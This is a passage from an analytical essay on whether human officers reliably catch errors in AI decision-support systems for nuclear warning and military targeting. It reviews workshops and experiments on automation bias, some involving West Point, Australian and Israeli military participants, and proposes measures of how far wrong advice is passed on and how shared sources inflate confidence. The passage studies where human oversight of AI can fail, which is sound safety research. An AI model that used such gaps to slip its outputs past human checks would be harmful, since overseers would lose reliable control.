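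Rautenbach, a Canadian researcher on nuclear risk, has made the argument most persistently. He worries that software could work as its programmers instructed but not as they intended, giving decision-makers faulty information that looks accurate and raising the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". Engineers have to train such systems largely on simulated data, and a system that does well in the laboratory may fail on something slightly unfamiliar. He grants that AI could greatly reduce the chance of nuclear use, and he mainly objects to rushed adoption.

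In a longer study, *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022), Rautenbach considers software that would forecast an attack before any launch. At workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2020, participants found it hard to believe that a state would strike first on a forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for early-warning data. Rautenbach doubts that leaders would be so patient in a crisis, particularly if trust in software keeps growing. He adds that waiting for the missiles to appear would defeat the purpose of the forecast. This is a good objection to the participants' view, though it may be a better reason for a state not to buy the software than for expecting its leaders to act on a forecast. By 2023 his conclusion had appeared as a headline, *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe for nuclear weapons*. His evidence comes from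 cases in other fields, such as the résumé filter and image classifiers that fail when someone rotates the object, and from reasoning about what the same faults would do in a warning centre.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, agrees that a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security". Kahn sees the main danger in how people use AI systems and sometimes over-rely on them. But she wants armed forces to adopt AI, neither too slowly nor carelessly, and thinks they are unusually well placed to control how their members use it, through testing, doctrine and training. The essay discusses military AI in general and offers no new data. It supports the claim that people pass on machine errors, but does not conclude that they must.

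*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper on the programme of the British International Studies Association's June conference, makes a bolder claim. According to its abstract, evidence suggests that AI decision-support systems may systematically push decision-makers toward aggression by speeding up decisions to use force and creating an illusion of certainty. The paper combines behavioural theory with a comparison of alleged AI targeting systems in Gaza and Ukraine. The conference has posted no presentation materials, and the abstract gives no figures.

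Software that missed real threats would push people toward calm if they simply passed on its advice, so a push toward aggression needs some further cause. Participants in the European workshop thought decision-makers would worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, so people may pass on alarming advice more readily than reassuring advice. Target selection in a war is also a doubtful guide to nuclear use, because the people choosing targets have already decided to strike something.

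Of these authors, Pogrebna, a behavioural data scientist, and Paul, a nuclear policy researcher, come closest to offering direct evidence. Their evidence comes from a workshop of strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. Groups worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round they had only diplomacy, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added AI warnings that marked where bias might enter but made no recommendations. Participants then compared the rounds and said where they thought bias had appeared.

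They settled on seven biases that matter most in nuclear crises, including the illusion of control, overconfidence and the assumption that the adversary always acts in bad faith. Pogrebna and Paul also mapped how errors might build up between detection and decision, with each stage inheriting the biases of the one before:

| Stage | What software might supply | Human bias that may enter | Main risk |
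| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Automated alerts | Filling gaps in the data with existing beliefs | False positives |
| Interpretation | Predictive models, threat assessments | Assuming bad faith; seeing only one's own side as defensive | Wrong models |
| Deliberation | Decision support, generated options | Deference and groupthink; worst-case thinking | Selective trust |
| Decision | Risk analysis, recommendations | Illusion of control; overconfidence | Errors of inference |

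The map is a hypothesis about how a crisis would unfold. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how often groups followed the AI system, and in much of their material participants imagine what real leaders would do. The organisers had also told participants that the subject was bias, so they were likely to find some. Each group played the same scenario in the same order, so any improvement in the last round might have come from practice. The workshop is useful for identifying mechanisms that informed people find plausible, but it does not show how strong any of them is.

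Participants described trust in AI as selective, which complicates a simple laundering view. Groups tended to embrace outputs that agreed with their expectations and set aside those that did not, although people who were unsure of themselves might rely on the system either way. So people do stop some machine advice, but Pogrebna and Paul worry that they sort it by whether it fits what they already think. Few groups could picture a user pausing to ask about the model's assumptions or data.

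Petrov also judged a warning partly by what he expected when he doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles. Whether this habit stops an error depends on what the person already believed. When no one expects an attack, it would tend to stop a false alarm but let a false reassurance through. When everyone expects one, it would tend to let the false alarm through and stop the false reassurance. If selective trust is as common as the participants thought, human judgment is least reliable at catching false alarms during a crisis, when they are most dangerous.

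### Whether machines differ from other advisers

Defenders of the firebreak view have a strong reply, because all advice frames a decision. When Odom phoned Brzezinski to report 220 missiles and then 2,200, those numbers gave Brzezinski a starting point. In Blair's account of a modern launch decision, the President hears a short briefing in which officers have already chosen the facts and the options. A watch officer can take an ally's silence as a sign of safety, and a general can stop checking the work of a colonel who is always right. Kahn points out that armed forces have long built systems that shield people from raw data, partly on purpose. If software frames decisions only as staff and sensors always have, the laundering view describes a problem with hierarchies that AI does not add to.

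Engineers can test a program on a thousand old cases and measure its bias, which nobody can do with a human officer. Deferring to a machine is also sometimes correct. Kahn's example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose manual tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But the US Navy has observed many catapult launches, and nobody has a comparable record for warnings of nuclear attack.

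To answer the reply, supporters of the laundering view have to name something that software does and human advisers do not. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, a 2025 article on AI and Russian ideas of deterrence, lists speed, opacity and algorithmic bias as what AI adds to nuclear decisions. Bias alone is not enough, since human advisers are also biased.

Speed is a weak explanation for why people would pass on AI advice in missile warning, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and faster software could leave more time to question the warning. Speed may matter more in a crisis that builds over days. If officials come to expect a new assessment every few minutes, they may feel they have to respond to each one.

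Scale makes a clearer difference. An analyst who distrusts a colleague's summary of forty reports can read all forty, but if software has summarized forty thousand, no person or team can read them in time, so the analyst must use the summary or do without it. One change to a ranking rule could also alter what every analyst in an agency reads that morning, whereas one officer's prejudices affect only the papers he handles.

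Most people would probably say that machine advice differs from a human adviser's because it is opaque. Lin argues that machine learning can give statistical grounds for a conclusion but cannot, without other techniques, explain its causes, while a colonel can at least try, though his explanation may be a rationalisation. Explanations may also help less than one would hope. In a large clinical study that Stein cites, biased AI advice cut doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations were added, the drop was still 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. An officer also knows a colonel in a way she does not know new software. If he tends to exaggerate the Russian threat, she can discount what he tells her. She could learn a program's habits in the same way, but only if its makers did not keep replacing it with new versions.

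The best answer is that the same error can reach many advisers at once. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, as assumed earlier, and three advisers each report signs of one. Each report is ten times as likely if the attack is real as if it is not. If the advisers reached their views independently, the President should now put the chance of an attack at about 50 percent. If all three relied on one program and added nothing of their own, their reports count as one, and the chance is about 1 percent. The President might not be able to tell from the conversation which case he is in.

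This problem also arises without AI. In June 1980 one failed chip caused screens at several headquarters to show missiles that did not exist, and intelligence agencies have long had to watch for reports that seem independent but come from a single source. People who share a doctrine also share its mistakes. The European workshop's participants thought that suspicion of an adversary persists largely through institutional memory, which can outweigh a lone sceptic's doubts. Members of a human staff are therefore less independent of one another than they look, and the question is how much AI would add to the agreement that training and habit already produce.

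AI could make people's judgments much less independent in places where nobody expects it. Dual phenomenology guards against a shared fault in the sensors, but no comparable rule ensures that an intelligence analyst, a STRATCOM planner and an allied liaison officer use different language models. If Shanahan is right about unlabelled use, they may not know that they share one. Using different models may not be enough either, because developers train many of them on much the same text. The laundering view is therefore easier to defend if it is narrowed to cases where several people think they are checking one another but all started from the same output. A clearly marked score from one tool to one officer raises only the ordinary difficulties of taking advice. Asking each person where their view came from would expose a shared source if they knew the answer, but Blair's schedule allows only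 about a minute for the whole briefing.

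## What each view predicts and how to measure it

The same results can support both the firebreak view and the laundering view, so the two sides have to agree on what to count before evidence can settle their dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly marks 100 harmless tracks as probable missiles. An officer dismisses 80 of the alerts and reports medium confidence in an attack for the other 20. Without the software, she would have reported medium confidence for 2 of the same tracks. A supporter of the firebreak view can correctly say that she stopped 80% of the software's errors, and a supporter of the laundering view can correctly say that the software made her ten times as likely to raise a false alarm.

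### Measuring transmission

For wrong advice, a simple formula gives transmission:

Transmission = P(act given wrong advice) − P(act given no advice)

"Act" means taking the step the advice points to, such as reporting medium confidence. The officer's transmission is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. A less skilled colleague might report medium confidence for 20 of the tracks with the software and 15 without it. He rejects as much wrong advice as she does, but his transmission is only 5 points because he would raise most of his false alarms without the software. The formula also works for false reassurance, where the step is reporting no threat.

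The comparison group, which gets no advice, should still see everything except the machine's judgment, because an officer without the software would have the radar track, the news and a telephone. For software that filters tracks, this means showing the group the unfiltered feed. Doing so is harder when a system fuses its sensor data and never displays the separate readings. Another group could receive the same wrong estimate from a human colleague. If officers followed the colleague just as often, that would support the defenders' reply that software only frames decisions the way staff always have, at least for a single estimate given to a single officer.

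Much of the research on AI advice does not measure transmission. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Thirteen measured over-reliance, or how often people accept incorrect advice, which is only the first half of the transmission formula. Eight measured how often people's decisions matched the AI's, which is weak evidence of influence because the two might have agreed anyway. Only about five compared people's accuracy with and without the advice.

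In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds, so the first answer is a baseline of a kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagree. When a person starts out right and receives wrong advice, keeping her answer counts as correct self-reliance and switching counts as over-reliance. Under the formula in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), her relative self-reliance is the share of these cases in which she keeps her answer. If the officer in the example had answered first, she would have started out right on 98 tracks and kept her answer on 80, a relative self-reliance of 82 percent.

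That design probably makes human judgment look like a better safeguard for missile warning than it is. A duty officer usually sees the alert before she forms a view of the track, whereas people who have already committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it. The participants were also unlike warning crews, since 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers.

A missing baseline can also make bad advice look more harmful than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The 37-point gap for the experienced group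 includes both the harm from bad advice and the help from good advice. If they would have rated 70 percent correctly unaided (an assumed figure), wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points and right ones raised it by about 12.

### Letting correct advice through

An officer who ignored every alert would never pass on wrong advice, but she would also ignore the alert for a real attack. So a safeguard must also let correct advice change decisions when it should. The record of Cold War false alarms can't show whether people meet this second requirement. None of those warnings was real, so an officer who would have dismissed any warning would have the same perfect record as one with excellent judgment.

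*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 percent, compared with a group that had no software. If all errors count equally, and the software is as likely to fail on one prescription as on another, these figures imply that it reduces errors overall only when it is right in more than about 60 percent of cases. No such simple threshold exists for nuclear warning, where a false alarm and a missed attack have very different consequences. A state whose forces can survive an attack should accept a larger loss of correct advice to stop wrong advice.

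One requirement can be met without the other. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for how often an officer would report at least medium confidence. In the three rows with software, the alert is wrong for the harmless tracks and correct for the real missiles.

| Arrangement | Harmless track | Real missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 2% | 50% |
| Software alone | 20% | 95% |
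| Software, with a general instruction to distrust it | 8% | 60% |
| Software, with a separate view of the radar data | 5% | 93% |

The instruction to distrust the software cuts transmission of wrong advice from 18 points to 6, but it also cuts the gain from correct advice from 45 points to 10. The separate view of the radar reduces transmission of wrong advice further and preserves more of the gain from correct advice. In a study that tested only wrong advice, both safeguards would look successful and about equally effective.

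### Counting one alert twice

Transmission concerns the officer, while legitimation concerns the people who hear from her. Legitimation is easiest to see in odds, where each new piece of evidence multiplies the existing odds.

The earlier assumption of a 0.1 percent chance of an attack before any warning is equivalent to odds of 1 to 999. In this example, software then raises an alert that is 100 times as likely if an attack is under way as if it is not. The 0.1 percent and the factor of 100 are both invented.

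- After the alert, the odds are 1 × 100 to 999, or 100 to 999. The probability is 100 / 1,099, about 9 percent.
- If the leader then counts an analyst's report as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds are 100 × 100 to 999, or 10,000 to 999. The probability is 10,000 / 10,999, about 91 percent.

If the analyst only repeated the alert, a leader who counts her report as new evidence is making the same mistake as a President who counts three advisers as three sources when all of them relied on one program. Given the alert, her report is as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so it should multiply the odds of an attack by 1 and leave the probability at 9 percent.

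Real analysts fall somewhere between repeating an alert and finding independent evidence for it, and the same method shows how much their endorsement should count. If an analyst always endorses a correct alert, her endorsement should multiply the odds by 1 divided by the share of false alerts she endorses. An analyst who endorses 90 percent of false alerts raises the probability only from 9 to 10 percent. One who endorses 20 percent multiplies the odds by 5 and raises it to about 33 percent. Only an analyst who catches 99 false alerts in every 100 would justify the leader's 91 percent. Legitimation in this sense is therefore partly justified, and the worry is that an endorsement raises a leader's confidence more than it should. To measure this, an experimenter could give some leaders the bare alert and others the same alert with an analyst's endorsement, then compare how much the endorsement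 raised their estimates with how much it should have.

People make this mistake in laboratory experiments. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. One group saw four independent estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other saw the first estimate, 12, and then the average of 12 with each of the others, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. The second group could work out the original four numbers from the averages, so both groups had the same information and should have answered 7.75. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, which had partly counted the 12 again with each average. Participants who saw the averages fell roughly into two types, those who corrected for the repeated 12 and those who treated the averages almost as if they were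 independent estimates.

These participants knew exactly how the experimenters had produced each number and had passed a test on it. A President who hears three officers on a conference call usually lacks that knowledge. But the error disappeared when Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two numbers, and a President may just as easily recognize when a single officer is only passing on a single clearly marked alert. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in *Psychological Science* in which participants were as confident in a consensus that came from one source as in a consensus of independent sources.

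The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) examined why US intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. It faulted the President's daily intelligence briefs for suggesting "many corroborating reports where in fact there were very few sources". It also found that agencies had sometimes told senior policymakers about evidence of weapons programmes but not about later information that cast doubt on it. AI-written summaries could make it harder to notice when several reports repeat the same source, since software can easily reword one report for several readers.

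### Two officers and one wrong alert

States often respond to the risk of human error by adding a second person, and how much this helps depends on whether the two people's errors are independent. Suppose that a wrong alert goes up the chain of command only if two officers endorse it, and that each endorses 30 percent of wrong alerts. If they judge independently, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of wrong alerts go up the chain. If the second officer sees the first one's verdict and endorses 90 percent of the wrong alerts that the first endorsed, 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent do.

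Testing the officers separately would not reveal that they tend to endorse the same false alerts. If, of every hundred false alerts, the first officer endorses 30 and the second endorses 27 of those 30 plus 3 of the 70 she rejects, each stops 70 percent of errors when tested alone. The state might assume their errors are independent and conclude that together they stop 91 percent, when in fact they stop 73 percent.

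Wrong alerts can also get past both officers because some are more convincing than others, and a convincing one will tend to fool both even if they never speak. If each officer endorses 55 percent of the more plausible half of wrong alerts and 5 percent of the cruder half, each still endorses 30 percent overall, but about 15 percent now get past both. Hiding the first officer's verdict from the second would lower the share that gets past both from 27 percent towards 15, but lowering it from 15 to 9 would take a different source of information.

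The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly gave three reasons why adding guards might not make nuclear facilities safer. One fault may defeat all the guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and the organisation may take more risks because it feels safer. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* replied that Sagan's reasoning shows the need to think carefully about the number of guards but doesn't settle whether adding more would bring a substantial benefit. The benefit of a second officer likewise depends on how the first responds. Even the deferential second officer reduces errors from 30 to 27 percent if the first officer stays as careful as before. But if she relaxes because somebody else will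 check, and endorses 35 percent of wrong alerts, 31.5 percent get past both officers, which is worse than she did alone.

Independent judgment also stops more correct alerts. If each officer independently endorses 95 percent of them, only about 90 percent get past both. A second officer protects against false alarms only if both must endorse an alert. If either could send one up the chain alone, two independent officers would pass on 51 percent of the wrong alerts, far more than one officer would.

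### Where the two views part

With these measures, the two views make different predictions on four points.

| Point in dispute | Firebreak view | Laundering view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often professionals follow wrong advice | Rarely more often than they would make the same error unaided | Much more often, even when they are experienced and believe they have checked |
| What stakes and time pressure do | Fear of a catastrophic mistake makes people look harder | Pressure leaves less time to look, and extra effort doesn't correct the framing |
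| Whether endorsement adds weight | Leaders give an endorsement about the weight it has earned | Leaders treat a repeated alert as a second opinion |
| Whether safeguards can restore independence | Separate data, training and second officers cut transmission and keep the benefit of correct advice | Checkers go on sharing a source or following each other, so approvals multiply faster than independent checks |

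The word "reliably" in the firebreak view needs a number. If a serious wrong alert occurs once every ten years, an officer who endorses 20 percent of them passes on one every 50 years on average, and an officer who endorses 2 percent passes on one every 500 years. A supporter of the firebreak view might accept the second rate but should be uneasy about the first, even though the first officer rejects 80 percent of wrong alerts. The selective trust described in the European workshop suggests that the share of wrong alerts officers endorse may also differ between peace and crisis.

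Stakes and time pressure usually come together in a nuclear crisis, but they could have opposite effects, so experiments need to vary them separately. Enke and Zimmermann tested the effect of stakes by tripling participants' payments. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the median double-counting of information from a shared source was 0.68 at normal payments and 0.65 at triple payments, even though participants spent longer on the problem when the payments were higher. This is some evidence against the idea that people will correct for a shared source when a decision matters more, but it is weak evidence about nuclear war because the high-stakes sessions paid about €20 on average.

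The laundering view is right only if its predictions about professionals and about endorsement both hold, and either could hold without the other. The danger arises when professionals pass on much of the AI's influence and their endorsement is not discounted. An experiment that measures only one of these can therefore refute the laundering view but can't confirm it.

The laboratory results offer the firebreak view the most support on safeguards. In another version of their experiment, Enke and Zimmermann had participants alternate between independent and overlapping estimates and told them to pay attention to which kind they were seeing. Average double-counting fell by about 0.25 on the same scale. The participants already had the mathematical skill, and most got the answer right once they noticed the overlap. A warning centre could achieve a similar reduction only if somebody there knew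 which reports overlapped and could say so before the President decided.

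## Experiments on whether military and security professionals follow wrong advice

Most experiments on AI advice use members of the public or online crowd workers, so they provide little evidence about whether professionals do better. A few research teams have tested officer cadets in the United States and Australia and military personnel in Israel. A separate study measured how well nearly 1,900 national security officials judge uncertain claims without a machine. None of these studies used missile-warning crews or a nuclear scenario. The cadets and military personnel resisted wrong advice fairly well, which gives the firebreak view some support, but the experiments mostly tested situations in which participants could see the evidence for themselves.

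### An aircraft game with 9,000 players

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft on a screen was friendly or hostile. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents. Participants learned a few identifying features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and could see only part of the aircraft.

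In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood. The instructions described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

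Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human, perhaps because they expected an unfinished algorithm to do better than a partly trained analyst.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that switching varied with participants' AI background, an index combining their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When the adviser was an AI, people at the bottom of the index switched an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think people with no background distrust AI, people with a little believe they understand it, and people with a lot know when to question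 it.

The top of this curve is based on data from few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1.

Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias because the advice was right about half the time, so some people who switched were correcting their own mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in an appendix, which compares how often participants who had done badly in practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse. Among people with little AI background, about 50 percent of these switches were improvements, so switching did not help them on balance. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were improvements. Experience with AI may therefore help unsure people judge when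 to follow its advice, which matters more for a safeguard than how often they follow it.

Self-confidence and difficulty also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less of the aircraft.

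### The same game at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the general public partly by arguing that they had no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. A later study gave a reason to expect a difference. Researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy at West Point tested 236 West Point cadets with the same game, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

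| Result | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as the researchers counted it | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 percent make both groups look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles them. The figures of 18.2 and 8.3 percent in the third row count only those rounds and also adjust for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95 percent range for the cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

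These adjusted rates are close to transmission as defined earlier, because the participants' first answers show what they would have done without advice. If first answers were wrong as often as in practice, wrong advice would have raised the cadets' error rate from 23 to about 31 percent and the public's from 48 to about 66 percent. The cadets' 8-point increase doesn't clearly support either view. Wrong advice led them to make more errors than they would have made unaided, which should rarely happen if the firebreak view is right, but they rejected wrong advice far more often than they followed it.

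If a warning system raised one serious false alarm every ten years, as in the earlier example, an officer who followed 8.3 percent of them, as in this result, would pass one on about every 120 years. At the ends of the 95 percent range, it would be about every 80 or 230 years. These are not estimates for nuclear warning, since identifying aircraft in a survey is a very different task, but they show that a rejection rate above 90 percent may not be good enough.

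The public is also an odd comparison group. Its practice score of 52 percent is hardly better than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking the advice of an adviser who might know more, but most cadets could do the task and so had something to lose by switching. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

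### Whether the adviser was human, and how well tested

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it had not. The rate was almost the same for human advisers (6.1 percent) and AI advisers (6.5 percent). The study's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are safer to use than the rates themselves. Among the young, educated members of the public, neither what they were told about testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference.

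The small gap between human and AI advisers supports the firebreak view that software frames decisions no differently than staff always have. If cadets treat a wrong verdict from an algorithm much like one from an analyst, AI adds no influence of its own, at least when one person receives one verdict. The game could not test what happens when many advisers share a source.

The researchers regard the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Asking how well a tool has been tested is better than asking whether it is a machine. In the game, though, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets were trusting a claim about accuracy that they could not check. A missile-warning officer would be in a similar position if the makers of a new system assured her that it had done well on simulated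 attacks. The result suggests that this assurance would make her more likely to follow the system when it was wrong.

The adviser in the game was an algorithm or analyst that gave a one-word verdict of friendly or enemy, though Defense One described the error in the study as trusting a mistaken chatbot. A language model could have given reasons and answered a cadet's questions, which might have made a wrong verdict easier to expose or more persuasive. The game provides no evidence for either effect.

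### What the 44 percent counts

The researchers also reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. They called this algorithm aversion and concluded that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them better at accepting correct advice. If so, the cadets would not meet the second requirement for a good safeguard, which is to let correct advice through.

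The number probably doesn't mean this, because the table's totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice agreed with the participant. The researchers' description suggests that they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the table has too many rounds for that. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in about 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 rounds, and the table has 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the table has 1,592.

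This matters because the researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it. They seem to have counted a cadet as rejecting correct advice if she correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer.

The cadets' scores support this reading. The researchers recorded 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, and the AI was right in roughly 260 of the 516 rounds, about half. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets must have started with a wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those 260 rounds. Yet they had answered 77 percent of practice rounds correctly, and even the public, who were close to guessing, should have started with a wrong answer only about half the time.

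The 44 percent is almost certainly too high, probably by a large margin, because most of these cases are likely to be cadets who were right from the start. The researchers' comparison between the two kinds of error, which made aversion look many times more common than automation bias, fails for the same reason. Finding the real rate would require the answers from each round, to count only the rounds in which the cadet began with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one.

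Even a correct count would need careful interpretation. The advice was right only about half the time, so a cadet who ignored all of it would have done at least as well as one who followed it. The researchers acknowledge that cadets might have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

### Advice that comes before the first answer

The limitation that matters most for the laundering view is that every participant in the aircraft game answered before seeing any advice. The screen also reminded them of their first answer before they gave a final one, which may have encouraged them to stick to it.

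The cadets' 8 percent is evidence about whether people abandon a judgment they have already made, and it probably understates how much of a machine's influence they pass on when its advice comes first. Suppose the word "enemy" had appeared beside the aircraft from the beginning, as an alert usually does for a warning officer, and had led 15 cadets in 100 to see an enemy tail where they would otherwise have seen a friendly one. Their first answer would already be wrong and they would have no reason to change it, so an experiment that counts only changes after the first answer would measure the machine's influence as zero. For the same reason, the game cannot detect the effects of anchoring on a machine's number, a summary that leaves out a report, or a list that leaves out an option, which are the main ways advice influences decisions on the laundering view.

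The game also did not test omission errors, such as when an analyst relaxes and misses something because her software has not flagged it. In no round did the adviser fail to raise an alert when it should have, and participants who received no recommendation could not revise their answers.

The researchers also left the harder rounds out of their test of automation bias, because these rounds completely hid one of the identifying features, so participants could not check the advice by looking. This was reasonable if the aim was to count clear mistakes. But missile warning is more like the harder rounds, since nobody at NORAD can directly see whether a missile is coming.

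In an Australian experiment, the advice was on the screen from the start. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 officer cadets played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 acted clips of about 20 seconds each. In some, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in others, somebody walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Cadets fired by clicking a mouse, and the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

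Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, with a box around an item and a word beside it. The labels were correct in some of these clips and incorrect in others. This let the researchers compare decisions made with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, which was necessary to measure how much the labels influenced decisions.

The researchers found that the labels made no detectable difference. They think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see to give the labels little weight. They also point out that both supporters and critics of military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

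This counts against the idea that advice always shapes judgment when it arrives first, but the sample was small. The 81 cadets made 972 decisions, and if a third of the clips had wrong labels, about 324 decisions involved wrong advice. If cadets made the wrong decision 20 percent of the time without labels (an assumed figure), the margin of error on the comparison would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because each cadet made several decisions. The experiment could easily have missed a 5-point increase in errors. An increase of that size would be small for a shooting exercise but large for an officer who normally reports a threat on 2 percent of harmless tracks.

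The finding also raises a problem for the firebreak view, because the correct labels did not help the cadets either. Ignoring good advice is tolerable for a gunner who can see a rifle for herself, but not for a warning officer, who knows about a launch only through instruments.

The two cadet studies suggest that people resist wrong advice well when they can see for themselves what the advice describes. Participants could look at the picture in the aircraft game and the video in the Australian clips. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had a similar advantage because they had direct access to the sensors. No experiment in this section tested what trained people do when they can't check the advice this way.

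### Israeli personnel and a targeting system

The largest study with military participants involved decisions to kill. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross 2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments using a replica of an AI decision-support system that recommends targets to the military. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total, according to the abstract reproduced on Bruce Schneier's website (Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

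Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this setting. He complains that legal scholars and ethicists have so often claimed that commanders will approve AI targets without scrutiny that this may become conventional wisdom before anybody has tested it. He also stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

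His complaint is fair, and the result is a real problem for the view that soldiers defer to machines because they are machines. It is weaker evidence against the laundering view, which concerns how far advice changes decisions, because comparing two advisers shows only which one has more influence, not how much either has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that personnel approve 60 percent of strikes that a human officer recommends and 50 percent of those that the AI recommends. They trust the AI less, but if they would have approved only 20 percent of the same strikes with no recommendation, the AI has still raised approvals by 30 percentage points.

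Calling the result algorithm aversion also assumes that the AI deserved as much trust as the human officers. Approving fewer strikes when an unfamiliar system recommends them may be good sense, but we can't tell without knowing how accurate the recommendations were. A reader who summarised the paper below Schneier's post noted that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If the summary is right, participants' own traits and feelings affected their decisions, as did the source of the advice. Participants in the European workshop similarly suspected that people accept the outputs that suit them.

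According to Schneier's copy of the abstract, explainable-AI features led to more thoughtful evaluations and less aversion. Being more willing to act on a recommendation helps when the recommendation is right, but when it is wrong, extra detail could bring back some of the errors that suspicion had stopped. In the clinical study described earlier, explanations did little to protect doctors from biased advice.

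Caution about a strike also may not carry over to a warning. A commander who doubts a target recommended by an AI can refuse to approve it, which is clearly the cautious choice for the civilians nearby. But a warning officer who doubts an alert may think the cautious choice is to report it anyway, in case it is real.

### How well officials judge without a machine

If people resist advice because they trust their own judgment, the quality of that judgment matters. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the judgment of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Many were officers on courses that colonels normally have to take. He gave each official 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current military, political and economic facts, and asked for the chance that each was true. For example, officials estimated the chance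 that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

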